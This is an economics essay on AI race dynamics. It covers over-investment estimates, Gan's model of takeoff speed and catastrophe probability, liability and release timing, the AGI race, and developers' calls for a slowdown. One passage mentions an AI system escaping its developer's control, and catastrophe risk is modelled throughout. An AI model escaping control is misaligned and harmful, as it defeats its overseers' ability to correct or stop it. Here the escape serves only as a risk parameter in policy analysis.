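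Suppose an insurer spends $100 million a year on processing claims. It pays $80 million to 1,000 workers, who earn $80,000 each, and $20 million to a software company, which makes a profit of $15 million. The winner of an AI race offers to do the same work for $90 million, and its running costs are $20 million. The losing developers get nothing. The effect on S depends on whether the displaced workers find other jobs.

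| $ million a year | No new jobs | New jobs at $60,000 | New jobs at $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer's profit | +70 | +70 | +70 |
| Insurer's saving | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Software company's lost profit | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| Workers' lost pay | −80 | −20 | 0 |
| Outside benefit (S) | −85 | −25 | −5 |
| Social value (W) | −15 | +45 | +65 |

S is negative in all three cases, and the developer's profit exceeds the social value. If nobody finds work, society is worse off because it spends $20 million to replace people who then produce nothing. If the workers find jobs that pay $60,000, society gains their new output as well as the processed claims. The table also assumes that the software company's staff and equipment, which cost $5 million a year, are equally useful elsewhere. If they stood idle, society would lose that amount too.

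Competition between developers changes who gains. Suppose it cuts the price of the AI service from $90 million to $30 million, and the workers find jobs at $60,000. The developer's profit falls from $70 million to $10 million, while the insurer's saving rises from $10 million to $70 million. S goes from −$25 million to +$35 million, but W stays at $45 million. The software company and the workers lose as much as before.

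## What do models of the AI race find?

Economists published several models of the AI race in 2026, and in most of them developers invest too much or move too fast. The benchmark for "too much" varies. In some models it is what would be best for the developers as a group, which counts business stealing but ignores users. In others it also includes what users gain, or what people would suffer if AI caused a disaster.

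### Investment at one and a half times the efficient level

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) models the building of AI data centres as a contest for a few dominant positions. A firm that invests more improves its chance of winning one, partly at the other firms' expense. Rungcharoenkitkul, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, fitted the model to company accounts and published deals. In the fitted model, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about 3 times if demand is less elastic, meaning that a lower price brings in fewer extra sales.

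Debt makes excess investment more dangerous. Firms borrow to commit money early. Chipmakers and cloud companies also invest in AI developers that agree to buy chips or computing power from them. If revenue disappoints, firms have to sell specialised equipment at a loss, and one firm's failure can spread to others with a stake in it. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) compares the AI boom with the canals of the 1830s, the railways of the 1840s and the dot-com companies of the 1990s. Each began with a real technological advance, attracted more capital than its profits could justify, and ended in a recession.

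What the 1.5 figure implies depends on what "efficient" means. Rungcharoenkitkul's summary compares investment with the technology's "social returns", which might include consumer surplus. But the BIS annual report, which presents results from the same model, defines net economic surplus as revenue minus capital spending and debt service, which excludes consumer surplus. The efficient level is therefore probably the one that is best for the industry, although the definition is attached to a single chart and isn't conclusive.

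### How large users' gains must be to reverse the result

Suppose, for illustration, that revenue is proportional to the square root of investment, so that quadrupling investment doubles revenue. (This assumption doesn't come from the BIS model.) If $1 trillion of investment brings in $2 trillion, then $1 trillion is the best amount for the industry, because the next dollar invested would bring in only one more dollar.

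| Investment, $ trillion | Industry revenue, $ trillion | Revenue minus investment, $ trillion | Revenue added by the last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | $1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.45 | 0.95 | $0.82 |
| 3.0 | 3.46 | 0.46 | $0.58 |

In the second row, a firm's last dollar still brings it a dollar, but 18 cents of that comes from its rivals. The industry loses only 5% of its possible surplus. The larger danger is that AI brings in less revenue than expected. If revenue were half as large, firms that had invested $1 trillion would break even, while those that had invested $1.5 trillion would lose $275 billion.

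Suppose each dollar of revenue is worth s dollars to society, because users gain more than they pay. The best investment for society is then s² trillion dollars. If firms invest 1.5 times the level that is best for the industry, they still invest too little for society when s is above √1.5, or about 1.22. Users would then have to gain more than 22 cents beyond the price for each dollar they spend. If firms invest 3 times that level, the threshold rises to √3, or about 1.73, and users would have to gain more than 73 cents.

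The plausible range for late 2026 was $3 to $5 of social value per dollar of revenue, so these thresholds are low. But they depend on the assumed square-root relationship between investment and revenue. The next table shows the threshold at which the result reverses if revenue responds more or less strongly to investment.

| Extra revenue from 10% more investment | Investment at 1.5 times the industry's best | Investment at 3 times the industry's best |
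|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | $1.36 | $2.28 |
| 4.9% (the square root) | $1.22 | $1.73 |
| 7.4% | $1.11 | $1.32 |

The top row may suit the less elastic case better, since firms in that case have to cut prices sharply to sell more. Even then, users need to gain only $1.28 for each dollar they spend.

A more serious problem is that the estimate of $3 to $5 is based on a survey about giving up AI altogether. The last dollar of investment may pay for a quicker answer or a slightly better model, and users may gain much less from that than from having AI at all. The square root also can't be right over a wide range. At $3 of surplus per dollar of revenue, s is 4, and the formula gives a best investment of 16 times the industry's preferred level. Shortages of chips and electricity would make such an expansion far more expensive than the formula implies.

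Losses to other people can also push s below one. In the earlier example of an insurer that replaced its claims staff, society gained less than the developer's profit even when the workers found new jobs at lower pay. If most AI revenue came from cases like this, firms would be over-investing by more than the BIS figure.

*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) compares AI companies with students who pay for ever more education to outdo one another. When rewards rise steeply with a model's ability, companies spend to the limit of their finances. Google, for example, had a cash flow of $165 billion in 2025 and planned to invest $185 billion in AI in 2026. This explains why companies might spend more than is good for them as a group, but users could still be better off.

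### Could a bubble be useful?

The July 2026 Caixin Global commentary *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* argues that private firms naturally invest too little in AI because so much of the value goes to others, and that the bubble in American shares is correcting this. It accepts that the United States may over-invest and destroy a great deal of capital if profits don't arrive quickly enough.

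Optimistic shareholders can have the same effect as a subsidy. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, will earn $8 billion and will give users a surplus of $4 billion. Society gains $2 billion if a company builds it, but a company will do so only if its shareholders wrongly expect it to earn at least $10 billion. The same optimism would also pay for a $10 billion data centre that earns $5 billion and gives users $2 billion, which would leave society $3 billion worse off. A government could at least try to match a subsidy to the benefits, whereas share prices depend on what investors expect to earn.

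The commentary urges China to catch up quickly to avoid permanent technological obsolescence. A country that catches up gains partly by taking profit from foreign companies, so it may make sense for China to spend more even if the world as a whole spends too much.

The disagreement with the BIS paper is smaller than it looks. Rungcharoenkitkul accepts that demand for AI "could justify a substantial expansion in computational power", as quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how much users would gain from the last tenth of the spending, which neither side has measured.

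### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is about the speed of research rather than the amount of investment. The economist Li Gan models three laboratories during a takeoff period, which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory always uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

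If any of the three laboratories causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything. If none does, each keeps a business of the same value, and one also wins a prize worth three such businesses. A laboratory that finishes a year before its two rivals, who finish together, has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three finish together.

Slowing down makes a catastrophe less likely, because safety research continues in the meantime. But if one of three laboratories slows down alone by a month, it loses 0.25% of its expected payoff to discounting and 2.5% because its chance of the prize falls. It will accept the delay only if doing so raises the chance of survival by at least 2.75%. Since each laboratory creates a third of the danger, a month's delay by all three would have to raise the chance of survival by at least 8.25%. If a common rule makes all three slow down together,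 nobody's chance of the prize changes, so an improvement of 0.25% is enough.

With n laboratories and a monthly discount rate r, the improvement that racing laboratories require is

nr + κ(n − 1)π,

compared with r under a common rule. Here π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, which Gan sets at one half. The symbol κ measures how much a head start matters. Gan sets it at 0.075, so each month's lead raises a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 8%. The formula gives 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%.

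The next table shows what happens when one or both reasons for haste disappear. In the second row, each laboratory fully accounts for the danger it creates for all three.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
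| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on whether we remove the contest before or after the other cause, which is that laboratories don't count all the danger they create. Ending the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. If laboratories already counted all the danger, the chance would be 33%, and ending the contest would supply the remaining 39% of the reduction. The two shares differ so much because each cause makes the other worse. Their average is 65%.

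Gan also considers a case in which racing brings a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. The contest then accounts for 69% of the reduction if it ends first and 20% if it ends second, an average of 44%.

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to produce that share. Gan therefore attributes to the contest whatever speed the other causes can't explain. No value of κ produces that share if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months at full speed or if the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%.

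The 69-month result depends on how much laboratories learn about safety while they wait. If they learned nothing, delay would only expose people to dangerous models for longer, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the laboratories down.

### Publishing everything at once

The three laboratories could also reach the 69-month pace without a rule on speed if each published its findings about capabilities immediately. All three would then work from the same knowledge, so none could get ahead and the race would end. Each laboratory's research would also advance everyone's models together, so each laboratory would weigh the whole danger of finishing sooner against the whole benefit, as under a common rule.

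Imitation here is immediate, so the winner gets no head start. In the earlier model of imitation, firms with nothing to gain from winning could go too slowly for society. The laboratories in Gan's model go at the best speed, but "best" is measured by their joint interest rather than society's.

Real publication would have a weaker effect. If a laboratory published its findings three months late, its lead would still improve its odds against each rival by about 25%, using Gan's value of κ. Laboratories could also keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever the laboratories published.

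### Adding users to the common rule

Gan notes that the common rule isn't a social optimum, because it ignores users and other outsiders. But including users wouldn't necessarily favour a faster pace. If the final models were worth ten times as much to users as to the laboratories, and a catastrophe would destroy that value too, the loss from a month's delay and the loss from a catastrophe would both be eleven times as large. The best speed would therefore stay the same.

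Users have a reason to want more speed if delay deprives them of benefits that a later catastrophe wouldn't undo, such as several years' use of better models during the takeoff. But the loss would have to be very large to justify racing. At the racing speed in Gan's main case, another month's delay raises the chance of survival by about 8.3%, so racing is best for society only if each month of delay loses 8.3% of everything at stake, or nearly two thirds over a year. In the case with a 25% chance of catastrophe, the figure is 1.7% a month, or about 19% a year. That is easier to imagine, but still more than six times the loss Gan assumes from discounting.

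### Harm to outsiders as a third term

The conditions for over-investment derived earlier weigh rivals' losses against outsiders' gains. Dangerous research adds the harm that haste does to outsiders. In the version that allows for imitation, firms move too fast if

**(n − 1)(Z − U) + E > S × r/(r + nh).**

E is the expected extra harm to outsiders from one more unit of speed, minus the harm they avoid because a dangerous race ends sooner. If E is large enough, firms move too fast even when imitation has removed any reason to steal business.

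Suppose a discovery would be worth $6 trillion a year to outsiders. Having it a month sooner would gain them $500 billion, and suppose it would lose rivals $20 billion. Suppose also that haste could cause a catastrophe costing outsiders $100 trillion, a little less than one year's world output. Getting the discovery a month sooner would then do net harm if it raised the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.48 percentage points. A small risk can therefore outweigh a very large consumer surplus, but making the comparison requires estimating a small change in the probability of an event that has never happened.

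Only harm that depends on speed belongs in E. If a discovery would be equally dangerous whenever it came, delay would postpone the harm without reducing it, so the harm would lower S instead. Lost wages can affect both E and S. Some workers would lose pay whether automation came in 2028 or 2032, while others would avoid the loss if they had four more years to retrain or retire.

### How much of the harm should a company pay for?

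In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a company can release its AI now, in which case the market will reveal whether it is safe, or wait and run tests that may give the wrong answer. Companies already consider some of the harm they might do, because courts could make them pay for it. The model includes this liability, the rest of the harm and consumer surplus, so it covers effects on outsiders more fully than the BIS or Gan models do.

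They find that a company with no competitors chooses the right time if

external harm / liability = consumer surplus / profit.

External harm is the part of the harm that the company doesn't bear. When the two ratios are equal, the company bears the same fraction of the harm as it keeps of the benefits, so its own gains and losses are in the same proportion as society's.

Suppose a safe product would bring $10 billion in profit and $30 billion in consumer surplus, while an unsafe one would do $400 billion of damage. The right liability is $100 billion, because the company then bears a quarter of the damage, just as it captures a quarter of the benefit. If there is an 8% chance that the product is unsafe, the company's expected gain from releasing it is 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = $1.2 billion. Society's expected gain is 0.92 × 40 − 0.08 × 400 = $4.8 billion, four times as much, so release is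 worthwhile for both.

If the company had to pay for all $400 billion of damage, it would expect to lose $22.8 billion, so it wouldn't release the product, even though society would be better off with it. If it had to pay only $20 billion, it would release the product even with a 20% chance that it was unsafe, because it would still expect to gain $4 billion. Society would expect to lose $48 billion.

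Earlier evidence put AI developers' capture share at roughly 5% to 14%, so by this rule they should pay for the same share of any damage. They could do so after an ordinary accident, but a company worth $1 trillion could pay for at most 1% of a $100 trillion catastrophe. If that company kept 10% of the benefits, it would release its product too soon. Liability alone therefore can't correct a company's timing when the possible harm far exceeds the company's value.

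### What competition changes

Even the right liability may not be enough when two companies compete. Suppose each would do $1 billion better by waiting for test results than by releasing now, but a company that waits while its rival releases loses $3 billion of future business. Both release early, neither gains customers from the other, and each ends up $1 billion worse off than if both had waited. Here business stealing affects the timing of a release rather than the amount of research.

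Choi and colleagues find that this premature release is more likely when entering first gives a larger advantage, and when the companies' technologies are more alike. Similarity matters because a company gains from entering first only if its rival would otherwise have had a safe product to sell. If each product has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that both are safe is 64% when their faults are independent, but 80% when they share the same design and so the same faults.

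Having similar products can also make companies wait too long. If two products have the same faults, one company's release reveals whether the other's product is safe. When tests are unreliable, each company may wait for the other to take the risk, although together they would do better if both released and started earning. As the chance of an unsafe product rises, companies go from releasing too early to releasing too little. If the risk is high enough, neither would release early even if they cooperated.

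Fear of missing out can also lead companies to release too early. In some cases, each company would wait if it expected its rival to wait, but would release early if it expected its rival to do so. A credible agreement or regulation could then delay both companies, and neither would want to break it. In other cases, each company wants to release early whatever it expects its rival to do, so an agreement without enforcement would fail.

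The model covers the release of products, but a laboratory can race in private while holding its products back. In the model, a company can also withdraw an unsafe product and stop any further harm. This assumption fits a faulty medical chatbot better than an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

### More laboratories, more danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, which raises the risk of doom once a firm succeeds.

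They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. This can be rational because a firm that drops out could still be harmed by a rival's AGI. Suppose winning is worth $100 billion to a firm, doom would cost it $200 billion, and AGI has a 40% chance of causing doom whoever builds it. The winner can expect to lose $20 billion (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200). A firm that leaves the race to a rival can expect to lose $80 billion (0.4 × 200), so it would rather win.

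Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each improve welfare in some circumstances. Their critical size is based on firms' expected gains and losses, so users could still benefit on average from a race that firms would rather avoid, or lose from one that firms would choose.

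In Gan's model, where each new laboratory brings its own computing power, adding laboratories also raises the risk of catastrophe. Two laboratories would spend 11% of their computing power on capability research and finish in 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and finish in under 15 months, with an 81% chance. Neither result accounts for the higher prices users would probably pay if laboratories merged.

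### Developers who ask for a slowdown

A contrary argument on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, is that the pace developers choose differs little from the pace that is best for society. That could be true even if business stealing and uncaptured benefits are both large, since they could roughly cancel out. The argument included a prediction that developers would lobby for collective restraint if they wanted it.

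In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. It also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

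By the argument's own test, this is evidence that developers go faster than they would jointly choose. It is weaker evidence that they go faster than is best for society, because rivals can gain from slowing down together at the public's expense. In the square-root example, cutting investment from $1.5 trillion to $1 trillion would raise the industry's surplus by about $50 billion. But revenue would fall by $450 billion, so if users gain $3 for every dollar they spend, they would lose about $1.35 trillion. The Associated Press reported in September that subscribers to AI chatbots had sued four developers on a related theory, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by supporting a slowdown.

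Developers might also want rules that hurt smaller competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Compliance costing $50 million a year would take half the revenue of a company with $100 million in sales, but a thousandth of the revenue of one with $50 billion. A leader might also hope to freeze its lead, though that doesn't explain why companies behind Anthropic supported the September call. Other possible motives are avoiding blame for an accident and preventing stricter laws.

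Amodei's plan includes outside testers and a government that could stop companies' training runs. Companies wouldn't need either if they only wanted to spend less. This makes concern about safety a more plausible motive, at least for Amodei, but it doesn't rule out a commercial motive as well.

Continued racing also does not prove that the calls are insincere. If one of the three laboratories in Gan's model slowed to the coordinated pace alone, the other two would cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve, and the laboratory that slowed would probably lose the prize.

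On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the only agreement that developers have signed together. It is a voluntary commitment to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan estimates that racing would still carry a 54% chance of catastrophe even if every laboratory raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. Safer research would make speed less dangerous, so laboratories would spend 75% of their computing power on capabilities.

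The wait that Amodei proposes is also short. If four much stronger models arrived during the takeoff, waiting 60 to 90 days for each would add 8 to 12 months in total. In Gan's model, the best common rule that adds no more than 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, while the best rule without that limit adds more than four years. Amodei's proposal therefore suggests a much smaller gap between the actual pace and the one developers would jointly prefer than Gan's model does, unless he asked only for what he thought Congress might accept.
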